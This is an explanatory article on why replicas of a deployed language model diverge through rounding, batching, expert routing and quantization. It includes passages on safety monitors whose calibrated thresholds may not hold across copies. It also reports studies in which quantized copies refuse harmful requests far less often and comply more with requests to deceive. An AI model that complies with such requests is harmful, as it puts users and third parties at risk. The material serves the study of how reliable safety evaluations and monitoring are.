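# Silent divergence between replicas of a deployed AI model and its consequences for safety

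## What counts as two copies of the same model

The operator of a public large language model loads the same weights onto many groups of chips, and each group answers requests on its own. Each running instance is a replica, or copy, and all the replicas together form a fleet. Users see a single product. Most safety work also treats the fleet as one model, and developers publish test scores for "the model" as though there were only one copy.

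Copies of a model that should be identical can still answer the same input differently. When this triggers no error or alert, it is called silent divergence. Its causes range from rounding in the last digits of a sum to chips that compute incorrectly. Often only the wording of the answer changes, but sometimes the divergence changes whether the model refuses a harmful request. How much it matters depends on what "the same model" should mean, and people use the phrase in at least four ways.

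### How a model picks a token

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. They stay fixed while the model is in service. The model processes text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It uses all the text so far to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

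Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case: a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. A formula called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens the probabilities when it is low and flattens them when it is high.

| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
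|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up order | 2.50 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask for clarification | 1.00 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| deny request | −1.00 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Greedy decoding, which interfaces usually label temperature 0, always takes the token with the highest logit, here "look up order". The margin is the gap between the two highest logits, here 1.15. A numerical disturbance changes the greedy choice only if it shifts the top logits relative to each other by more than the margin, so the choice is more likely to change when the top two are nearly tied.

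Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities. The randomness comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that produces the same stream of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Copies that share a seed therefore draw the same numbers, but they can still choose different tokens when a draw falls close to the boundary between two tokens' ranges. Suppose each draw is a number between 0 and 1. At T = 1, a draw below 0.637 selects "look up order", one from 0.637 to about 0.839 selects "escalate case", and the next range selects "ask for clarification". A draw of 0.70 gives "escalate case" on every copy. A draw of 0.8386 is just below the boundary, so a difference in the fourth decimal place of the probabilities can change the choice to "ask for clarification".

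Most current serving programs reach the same probabilities by a different method, described in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025). They add seeded random noise, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit and pick the token with the largest total. Here too, copies are most likely to diverge at near-ties, but the near-ties are now between the noisy totals.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that, across several chips, models and batch sizes, numerical noise had a negligible effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 and a significant one on those between 0.2 and 0.8. This is consistent with the softmax formula, in which a small change δ in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ/T, where T is the sampling temperature. At T = 1, the change is about 0.25δ for a token at 50% and 0.01δ for a token at 99%.

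A token flip is a change in the chosen token caused only by how the computation ran. The term covers only the first difference between two texts, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. One changed token can therefore change the rest of the answer, and later differences mostly follow from it.

### One request through a fleet

Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, as its code stood in August 2025. The example fleet holds four replicas of the model on two machines with eight chips each, with each replica split across four chips.

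1. A web server receives the prompt, converts it into tokens and attaches settings such as the temperature and a length limit.
2. A router sends the request to the least busy replica. Its load score is four times the number of waiting requests plus the number of running ones. A replica with two waiting and ten running scores 18, so it loses out to one with none waiting and fifteen running, which scores 15.
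3. Inside the replica, a scheduler adds the request to a batch, the set of requests that the chips process together. Requests can join or leave the batch between one token and the next.
4. The chips run the model on the whole batch. The software joins all the requests into one long sequence, with a mask that keeps each from reading the others.
5. A sampler picks one token for each request from its logits. The process then returns to step 3 until the answer is complete.

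By default, vLLM also stores intermediate results for prompt openings it has processed and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way, which is called prefix caching.

The serving stack consists of the hardware, compiler, numerical routines and scheduling software. A user who sends the same prompt twice, a second apart, may reach two different replicas, or the same replica processing a different batch of requests. No text leaks between requests, but the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers, and in computer arithmetic that order affects the last digits of the sum. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that this is why answers at temperature 0 still vary with how busy the server is.

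Commercial fleets can be more mixed than Gordic's example. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fleet that served Claude models on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, with each model split across tens of chips or more. The company holds these versions to "strict equivalence standards", and says the aim is for responses to have the same quality on every platform. This is a much looser requirement than producing the same numbers, and outsiders have little means of checking whether a fleet meets either one. *The Silent Hyperparameter*, a 2026 comparison of five serving programs, used self-hosted servers because managed platforms add components that the provider controls or hides.

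### Four standards of sameness

Two copies can be the same in any of these senses, from the strictest to the loosest:

- Identical bits. Both copies compute the same logits down to the last binary digit. *BlockLock* (2026), a proposal for reproducible serving, obtains this only with the hardware, software versions, numerical precision and shape of the batch all fixed, and with arithmetic that repeats exactly.
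- Identical tokens. Given the same prompt, decoding rule and seed, both copies produce the same text. Their logits may differ as long as the same token wins every time.
- Identical output distribution. Single answers may differ, but every possible answer is equally likely from either copy.
- Identical behaviour on what matters for safety. Both copies refuse the same requests and take the same consequential actions, whatever words they use.

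Authors disagree on what "bitwise" means. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, applies it to replay that produces identical tokens, whereas Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, reserve it for runs whose intermediate numbers also match. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) measures the two kinds of match separately. It reports the number of distinct texts over repeated runs, which is 1 when the tokens agree, and the largest gap between runs in the top five probabilities, which is zero when the bits agree.

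If two copies use the same sampler and meet one of these standards for every prompt and every seed, they also meet the looser ones. A spot check supports a much weaker conclusion. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, point out that matching greedy outputs show only that the most likely tokens agree. If one copy gives a word a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.99, both write it under greedy decoding, but they behave quite differently under sampling. Gao and colleagues propose a statistical test of whether samples from two sources come from the same distribution. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns against treating a pass as proof of faithful serving, since the test covers only the prompts and samples used.

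Two copies of a model can fail the strict standards and pass the loose ones. Joshi and colleagues imagine a model completing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". One run gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. Another run, with the additions in a different order, swaps the two probabilities. If each run is treated as a separate copy, the copies differ in their bits and, under greedy decoding, in their tokens, because one writes "eggs" and the other "butter". At temperature 1, the probability of each word differs by only a tenth of a percentage point between the copies, and a conventional statistical test would need around four million samples from each copy to detect the difference. The choice between eggs and butter also has no bearing on safety.

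With sampling, the tiny numerical difference in this example only slightly changes how often each copy writes "eggs". But with greedy decoding, one copy always writes "eggs" and the other never does, as long as conditions on each server stay the same. If the two tied ingredients were instead the opening words of a refusal and of a compliant answer, the same numerical difference would produce a refusal flip, a change between refusing and complying when only the serving conditions change.

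Some differences in output are harmless. When Thinking Machines asked one model about the physicist Richard Feynman many times at temperature 0, the answers were identical up to his birthplace. Most gave it as "Queens, New York" and a few as "New York City", both of which are true.

Verma ran three models on 1,000 school mathematics problems each, with prefix caching on and off, to compare changes in text with changes in results. Greedy decoding produced different text on 34 to 47% of the problems, depending on the model. Average accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +0.9 percentage points, which is small compared with the variation between batches of problems. Yet 1.1 to 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, and a similar or larger share went from wrong to right. Whether the copies "behaved identically" therefore depends on whether one compares average scores or individual answers. Such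 changes can offset each other in an average mathematics score, but it is much less clear that a needless refusal to one person offsets a dangerous answer to another.

### Intended variation, noise and lasting differences

Much of the variation between copies is deliberate. Random sampling gives different users different wording. Copies also work from different inputs. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026) notes that instances of a model have separate contexts and share no memory, and that many exist only long enough to finish one small task. An agent that searches the web or queries a live database may get a different reply each time, which gives it good reason to act differently. Silent divergence is the variation that remains when the prompt, memory, tool results, decoding rule and seed are all the same.

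Hydari and Iqbal give a short proof that two replicas should in principle produce identical answers if they have the same weights, software and preceding text, and their random number generators are in step. The same text gives the same logits, and the same logits with the same random draw give the same token. Appending that token keeps the texts identical, so by induction the whole answers match. The proof assumes a controlled computation in which identical text gives identical logits, and this condition often doesn't hold in a busy fleet.

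The remaining differences between copies may be noise or may be lasting. Noise depends on passing circumstances, such as how many other requests share the batch. Its effect varies from request to request and averages out over many of them. A lasting difference affects a particular group of servers, for example because they store the weights with fewer bits or contain a defective chip, and it persists no matter how many requests are sampled. Suppose that the copies on 98% of servers comply with 0.5% of harmful requests and the copies on the other 2% comply with 5%. The fleet average is 0.59%. Sampling more requests across the fleet makes the estimate of that average more precise, but the average doesn't describe either group.

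A lasting difference between replicas may also affect some users more than others. During Anthropic's 2025 incidents, routing was "sticky", so if one of a user's requests went to a misconfigured server, their next message was likely to go there too.

One can rarely tell from a single answer which kind of difference produced it. Karvonen and colleagues use statistics to test whether the discrepancies between a copy and a trusted recomputation are small enough to come from harmless rounding, or whether the copy has departed from its specification. They combine evidence from many tokens because one token usually carries too little signal to decide.

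### Three assumptions about copies

Safety practice and theory lean on the sameness of copies in three places.

Developers run safety tests on particular servers and assume that the results apply to the whole fleet. In its safety results for GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI reports scores by model and notes that evaluations are "subject to some variation". Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, identifies a narrower form of this assumption, in which evaluators test a prompt on its own and take a refusal as evidence that the model will also refuse when the same prompt arrives in a batch.

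*A monitor behaves as it did when its operator calibrated it.* A monitor is a model or classifier that scores another model's outputs, reasoning or internal activity for signs of harm. The operator collects scores on a set of known cases and picks a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. The threshold remains valid only if scores in deployment follow the same pattern as during calibration, on every copy of the monitor and for every copy of the monitored model. Karvonen and colleagues face a similar problem with their tool for checking whether a provider ran the promised model. They allow for it by calibrating on a pool of acceptable configurations, which can include several types of chip.

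*Copies choose alike.* In some arguments about cooperation, an agent reasons that its copies will make the same choice it does when facing the same decision, so it in effect decides for all of them. Hydari and Iqbal prove that this is literally true under certain conditions. Deployed copies seldom receive the same text, and their arithmetic may also differ, so the arguments need to treat similarity as a matter of degree. Similarity is the probability, from one agent's view, that a near-copy will make the same choice or change its choice in the same way. How high it must be for cooperation to be worthwhile depends on what each side stands to gain or lose.

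## How rounding and batching make copies give different answers

Two replicas with the same weights, software and chips can still give different answers. Computers round their results, so a sum can depend on the order of its additions, and that order keeps changing on a busy server. The differences are tiny and leave most tokens unchanged, but an answer of thousands of tokens is more likely to include one that changes.

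### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.004, which the machine rounds back to 1.00. Adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. The order of addition can therefore change the result, so (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ.

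Language models mostly run in one of two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16. BF16 covers a much wider range of magnitudes than FP16 but keeps fewer digits. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps far more digits than either but takes more memory and time. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds 1, 0.0016 and 0.0027 in two orders in BF16 and FP32. The FP16 row below is calculated with the same rounding rules.

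| Format | Bits for the digits | Gap between 1 and the next number | (1 + 0.0016) + 0.0027 | 1 + (0.0016 + 0.0027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 0.0078 | 1 | 1.0078 |
| FP16 | 10 | 0.00098 | 1.0049 | 1.0039 |
| FP32 | 23 | 0.00000012 | 1.0043 | 1.0043 |

Adding the first small number to 1 gives 1.0016, which BF16 rounds back to 1 because 1 is closer than the next value it can represent, 1.0078. The second small number is then lost in the same way. If the two small numbers are added together first, they come to 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up. Order also affects results in FP32, though the error is much smaller. Yuan and colleagues show that adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in different orders gives different last bits in FP32.

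A language model performs sums like these constantly. Each number that a layer passes on is typically a sum of thousands of products.

### Why a busy server changes the order

Researchers disagree about whether concurrent threads make copies give different answers. A graphics chip (GPU) runs many calculations in parallel, and if it added partial results in whatever order they finished, the total would vary at random. Yuan and colleagues give this common explanation and say that thread scheduling determines the order. Horace He, who wrote the Thinking Machines post, quotes their passage and argues that the real cause is something else.

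Some GPU operations work this way, using an instruction called an atomic add. But He points out that a typical forward pass (one run of the model from input to logits) contains none. When there are many requests, each core of the chip can complete whole sums by itself, and when there are few, the software can split each sum into pieces and combine them in a fixed order. He multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got the same bits every time. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a similar check on whole models. They processed each text twice, alone each time, and found no flips between the two passes in any valid run.

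So a forward pass repeats exactly if the whole batch is the same. On a public service, the batch rarely is:

1. More users send requests, and the scheduler puts perhaps 60 requests into a batch that held 6 a moment ago.
2. The software chooses how to divide the work according to the size of the batch. With a small batch it may split each sum across several cores to keep them all busy, while with a large one each core may do complete sums.
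3. The chip therefore adds the same numbers in a different order, and the last digits of the logits change.
4. If the top two tokens are nearly tied, the greedy choice may change as well.

These servers lack batch invariance, the property that a request's result doesn't depend on how many other requests are processed with it. Users can't see or control the other requests, so the variation looks random to them, even though the server would produce the same results given the same traffic. According to He, services running on ordinary processors or on Google's TPU chips have the same problem. It affects a single replica at two different times as much as two replicas at the same time. Since requests join and leave a batch between tokens, the batch size may change many times during one long answer.

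How the software divides up a single request can also matter. In an example from He, the software processes text in blocks of 32 positions, with 80 positions already in the cache and 48 new ones. A routine that handles the two groups separately needs five blocks, three for the cached positions and two for the new ones. A routine that processes all 128 positions together needs only four, so the sums are split up differently. This may be why Verma found that turning on prefix caching changed so many texts, although Verma didn't trace the cause.

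Different software can have a similar effect. Verma replaced one widely used routine for attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens, with another that implements the same mathematics. Between 39% and 55% of the answers changed, depending on the model. When Verma reran one of the models without changing the routine, under 1% of its answers changed. A fleet partway through a software upgrade could therefore diverge even if every replica had the same load.

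The effect of batch size is irregular. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured how often batching changed the margin in a small model running in BF16 on an NVIDIA chip. For texts of 384 tokens, it changed the margin on about 54% of steps with batches of 8 or 16, and on none with batches of 32. For texts of 512 tokens, it never changed the margin at any batch size they tried. They conclude that the changes come from switching among a few fixed ways of doing the arithmetic. An engineer who tested only 512-token texts would wrongly conclude that the copies were identical.

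### The Feynman prompt

Thinking Machines measured the effect on the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. It requested 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, each 1,000 tokens long, and got 80 distinct texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would be identical less than 8% of the time.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. That split made only two groups, so most of the 80 versions came from later differences.

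When Thinking Machines switched to batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 answers matched. This is strong evidence that batching caused the variation, though it comes from one prompt on one model.

### When a disturbance changes the token

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for a flip. Let z(v) be the logit of token v on one copy, and let Δz(v) be the amount by which it differs on a second copy. If token a wins on the first copy, the second copy chooses a different token if and only if, for some token b (and leaving exact ties aside),

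Δz(b) − Δz(a) > z(a) − z(b)

The right side is a's lead over b. Suppose a leads by 20.00 to 19.97. If rounding lowers a's logit by 0.02 and raises b's by 0.02, b moves ahead. If rounding raises both by 0.5, the order stays the same, because only the difference matters. So if no logit moves by more than ε, rounding can't reverse a lead greater than 2ε.

Yuan and colleagues report a case in BF16 where two runs favoured different words. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. In the first run, "know" led by about 0.125 in logits, which is the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. If the logits were in that range, a single rounding step could have erased the lead.

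To find where flips occur, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran a model with half a billion parameters in FP16, first on single texts and then on batches of 32, and compared 32,640 steps. Only 62 tokens (0.19%) flipped, all at the 1,405 steps with a margin below 0.05. Even at those steps, over 95% of tokens stayed the same.

They also compared number formats on one type of chip, again over 32,640 steps, and found 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. The smallest non-zero disturbance was 8 (2³) times as large in BF16 as in FP16, and 8,192 (2¹³) times as large in FP16 as in FP32. These are exactly the ratios expected, because FP16 has 3 more bits for digits than BF16, and FP32 has 13 more than FP16.

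Larger models also flip on about 1% of steps in BF16, as this one did. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested five models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on two mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark. It compared each request's output in a batch with a batch-invariant reference, and stopped counting once the texts diverged. The flip rate was between 0.3% and 1.3% for every combination of model and benchmark. In four of the five models, the reference run's token was always among the batched run's top three candidates.

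Near-ties explain most flips, but the fifth model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, fits this pattern less well. It is a small model trained to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of a larger one. In about a tenth of its flips, the reference token wasn't among the batched run's top 50. Chu and colleagues looked for a margin above which no flips occurred in their tests. For this model, some flips occurred at margins above 8, but none above 16. The largest disturbance in their calibration tests was 3.9, which can't overturn a margin above 7.8. So either a few disturbances were much larger than the calibration suggested, or something besides rounding was involved.

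Du and colleagues studied a stronger disturbance, a change in number format. Model developers publish one set of weights, and serving software converts it to the format set in its configuration, so one replica may run in BF16 and another in FP16. Under greedy decoding, the two formats produced different texts for 49 to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark, although repeated runs in the same format produced identical texts. For one small model, TinyLlama, they also measured the margin between the top two tokens. The median margin was about 0.00001 at the point where the texts diverged, compared with 5.9 for prompts where the texts agreed. In 30 of the 59 cases where the texts diverged, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16.

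Their results also show that a model can score almost the same in two number formats while getting different problems right. On 100 school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16, but it got 19 of the problems right in only one format, 9 in BF16 and 10 in FP16. Its scores were low partly because the test left out its usual chat formatting. A Llama model of the same size, tested with its usual chat formatting, scored 66%, and only 2% of its answers changed between right and wrong. On programming problems, only 26% of Qwen2.5-3B's outputs were identical in the two number formats, but the programs passed or failed the same tests 98% of the time.

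### From rare flips to different answers

Even a flip rate of 0.5% adds up over a long output, because the copies can separate at any token. If flips occur independently with probability p at each token, the chance that two copies have separated within n tokens is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Flip rate per token | Separated within 100 tokens | Within 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 39% | 99.3% |
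| 1.3% | 73% | over 99.99% |

At 0.5%, half of all pairs would separate within about 138 tokens, roughly a paragraph.

In a later BF16 test, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 197 mismatches in about 30,000 steps, a rate of about 0.65%, with answers averaging 119 tokens. From these figures, the formula predicts that 54% of answers would differ between the single and batched runs. The measured figure was 53.8%.

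The formula fails badly on the Feynman prompt. With a 0.5% chance of divergence per token, about 40% of answers should have diverged from a reference within 102 tokens, but none of the 1,000 did. The main reason is that the text determines where near-ties between tokens occur. On every replica, the model gives Feynman's date of birth a high probability but splits the probability almost evenly between ways of wording his birthplace. Copies therefore tend to diverge at the same few places, and if the opening of the answer has no near-ties, no copy will flip early.

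Flip rates also vary between prompts, so the formula overestimates how often long answers diverge. Suppose half of all prompts flip at 0.1% per token and half at 0.9%. The average is still 0.5%, but only 82% of pairs would separate within 1,000 tokens, compared with 99.3% if every prompt had the average rate. Nearly all of the remaining 18% come from the half with the lower flip rate.

The disturbances aren't independent either. If two replicas' batches lead the software to add numbers in the same order, the replicas will agree at every step, including at near-ties. For two replicas under varying load, the formula gives a reasonable idea of how quickly long answers diverge, but it can't predict what will happen on a particular prompt.

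### Drift while the texts still agree

While generating an answer, a model stores intermediate results for each earlier token, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Rounding differences enter this store, known as the KV cache, and affect later steps. Two copies can therefore produce the same text for a while even though their stored numbers differ slightly. If those differences grew as the text got longer, the copies would become more likely to choose different tokens towards the end of an answer, even after a long stretch of agreement.

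Chu and colleagues tracked the distance between the cached numbers in a batched run and those in the reference run. The distance stayed low and roughly constant until the first flip, then jumped by a factor of 12 to 82, depending on the model and on whether they measured keys or values. A jump is expected at that point because the two runs are then processing different tokens. The measurements don't rule out slow growth over several hundred tokens before the flip. For keys, the typical slope was at most 0.007 per token, against a base level of 0.4 to 1.4.

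Other measurements suggest that the margin matters more than accumulated error. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the size of the disturbance varied with position by only about 5% in a text they supplied and by 18% in a text the model generated. Du and colleagues found that the error accumulated through TinyLlama's 22 layers was about the same at steps that flipped as at steps that didn't.

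In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) argue that errors do accumulate in the cache. They ran three models in FP16 and compared generation with a cache to generation that recomputes everything at each step. All 31,500 pairs of answers differed. In a shorter test of 32 steps, they report a flip rate of about 1.1% in FP16 and zero in FP32, which supports rounding as the cause of those flips. But that rate is hard to reconcile with the main test, where answers were 128 tokens long. Even if 1.1% is a rate per step, only about three-quarters of those pairs would differ. The models also got just 1 to 7% of the problems right, far below normal, so something in the set-up other than rounding may have contributed. Nearly all deployed replicas use a cache, so this comparison provides little evidence about how they differ from one another.

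### Expert routing

Many large models, including Qwen3-235B, are mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router scores them for each token and selects only the top few. When two experts' scores are nearly tied, a small numerical difference can change which one is selected. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for training such models, gives the example of a token that goes to experts 2 and 7 in one run and to experts 2 and 8 in another. The token then passes through different weights, so the resulting change can be much larger than a rounding error.

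*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how often two programs running the same model, one for training and one for generating text, chose different experts. The model had 24 layers and used four experts in each. On average, the programs chose different sets of experts in 3.69 layers per token, and they agreed in all 24 layers for only 8% of tokens. For tokens where they disagreed in seven or more layers, the typical disturbance to a logit was nearly twice as large as for tokens where they agreed in every layer, and disturbances above 0.5 were four times as common. The disagreement may not have caused all of this increase. Two replicas with the same serving software should disagree less often than these two programs did.

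Direct evidence on batching is more limited. Verma ran one prompt in five different batches and counted the distinct answers, repeating the test five times for each model. Of the two ordinary models, one gave one distinct answer and the other gave two. Of the two mixture-of-experts models, one gave two and the other averaged 3.8. Verma didn't record which experts the models used, and the models differed in other ways, so routing is only a plausible explanation for the 3.8 average.

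### Scores, answer lengths and agents

Yuan and colleagues measured how these differences affect test results. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters under 12 configurations, combining two types of NVIDIA chip, two or four chips per replica, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. All 12 used greedy decoding, so in principle each model's score should have been the same in every configuration.

Across the 12 configurations, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. The competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Even so, the BF16 figure is about what one would expect if each answer had an independent 50% chance of being right. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the spread was about 1 point, although over 90% of the answers differed in wording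 between configurations, compared with only 2.2% in FP32.

Answer length varied even more. On the competition problems, the standard deviation of a typical answer's length in BF16 was over 9,000 tokens for each of the two reasoning models, and about 120 and 210 tokens for the other two models. Part of this gap comes from the length limits, which were 32,768 tokens for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the others. Long reasoning also contains more near-ties and gives copies more chances to diverge. Du and colleagues found that the share of prompts on which models agreed across formats was 10 to 15 percentage points lower for reasoning models than for ordinary chat models of the same size.

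In Yuan and colleagues' tests, token probabilities varied more with four chips than with two, slightly more on one type of chip than on the other, and more with small batches than with large ones. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, however, found that the disturbance was almost the same size for batches from 2 to 64, so the effect of batch size isn't settled.

Averaging over random samples makes the scores more stable, though each user still gets a single answer. Yuan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 on competition problems, using six configurations and a temperature of 0.7. With 16 answers per problem, the average score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across the configurations. With 64 answers it was 0.4 points, which was less than in FP32. Random sampling alone could produce spreads of this size.

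These measurements come from fairly small open models, and outsiders can rarely isolate the cause of variation in a commercial service. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that, at temperature 0, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave a different answer to a repeated prompt about a quarter of the time, while an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters did so less than a tenth of the time. Differences in load, chips or software could contribute to the gap.

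Small differences can also grow when a model acts as an agent, because a different command returns a different result, which shapes the agent's next step. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at real software repairs from a standard set of 500 tasks. They used two models with 32 billion parameters and one with 123 billion, each with two sets of tools, and ran every combination ten times.

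At temperature 0, one of the smaller models solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, depending on the run. The largest model averaged 63.8% with one set of tools, and the standard deviation was 1.6 points. Scores were not more consistent at temperature 0 than at the developer's recommended temperature in any of the six combinations. Attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to try different repairs. Bjarnason and colleagues didn't separate the effects of rounding from variation in the tools, such as how long a command takes to run, so their figures give the total variation an agent's operator would see.

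## Copies stored at different numerical precision

Rounding and batching cause differences that come and go with the load on a server. Quantization, which stores the model's numbers in fewer bits, causes a more lasting difference when only some replicas are quantized. A 4-bit copy uses about a quarter of the memory of the 16-bit original and usually scores nearly as well on general tests, so operators have good reason to use one. Most studies of quantization's effect on safety compare an original model with a quantized copy. Their results apply to a fleet if the operator quantizes the model on only some of its servers, or tests one version and serves another.

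### How quantization works

The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, called the scale:

stored value = scale × round(weight / scale)

For each weight, the memory holds only the whole number, round(weight / scale). It also holds one scale for each group of weights, often 64 to a group. INT4 gives each whole number 4 bits and INT8 gives it 8. A common rule, which *DurableUn* (2026) uses, sets the scale by dividing the group's largest weight (ignoring sign) by 7 for INT4 and 127 for INT8. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.35 and another weight is 0.12.

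| | INT4 | INT8 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.35 / 7 = 0.05 | 0.35 / 127 = 0.00276 |
| 0.12 / scale | 2.4 | 43.5 |
| Whole number in memory | 2 | 44 |
| Value the model uses | 0.10 | 0.1213 |
| Error | −0.02 | +0.0013 |

The error can be up to half a step, which is 0.025 for INT4 here and 0.0014 for INT8. One unusually large weight makes the steps coarser for its whole group, and methods handle this differently. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used 4-bit methods, use sample text to choose rounded values that change the model's outputs less. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, has its own formats, such as Q4_K_M, where the digit is the approximate number of bits.

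FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format, so the gaps between the values it can represent grow with the size of the number. The E4M3 version uses 3 bits for a number's digits, while E5M2 uses 2 and covers a wider range. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring values are 0.125 apart in E4M3 and 0.25 apart in E5M2.

Weight quantization rounds the model's weights once, before the copy goes into service. Activation quantization rounds the intermediate numbers that pass between layers while the model runs. Cache quantization rounds the stored keys and values, which take up a lot of memory when texts are long. An operator can combine these methods. For example, the label W4A4 means 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations.

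### Why the difference lasts

Quantized weights introduce the same rounding errors into every request. Activations and caches are rounded anew for each request, though the same text tends to produce the same errors. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) reran 100 prompts on two models with the same 16-bit weights and got identical text every time. When Kaya switched those models to 8 bits, only 8% of one model's answers and 35% of the other's matched the 16-bit answers.

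Different quantization methods also tend to make their largest errors on the same inputs. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found an average correlation of 0.82 between the sizes of the two methods' errors on web text. Rerunning a request on a second quantized replica is therefore a weak check on the first. However, the correlation covers only the size of the errors, so one method can still increase refusals while the other reduces them.

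Because the errors persist, repeated outputs can also give outsiders statistical evidence that a provider is serving a quantized copy.

### Copies that refuse less

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to 7 billion parameters. The tests measured text quality and how often the model refused harmful requests. In nine combinations, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points even though quality stayed within 2 points of the original's or improved. Seven of those nine were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ.

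| Model | Format | Change in text quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

A second judge model relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 90% of them, and all nine combinations stayed on the list. No humans checked the labels. The size of the loss also depends on how one counts refusals. The largest change for any GPTQ copy was 51 points when a judge model counted them, instead of 68.

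A change in numerical precision can affect a model's deception and instruction following more or less than its refusals. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) gave Qwen3-4B 300 prompts of each kind and had another model judge the answers.

| Share of prompts | 16-bit | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with a request to deceive | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Complied with a harmful request | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
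| Followed explicit instructions | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| Handled an ordinary user request | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |

With 300 prompts, the 11-point rise in deception at INT4 is probably real, but chance could easily produce the 4-point rise in harmful compliance. The INT4 copy still followed explicit instructions, so a general breakdown doesn't explain the rise in deception. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 57% to 78% at INT4, and a general breakdown may explain more of that change. The share of its answers stuck in repetition also rose, from 3% to 42%, and a judge may count some garbled answers as compliance.

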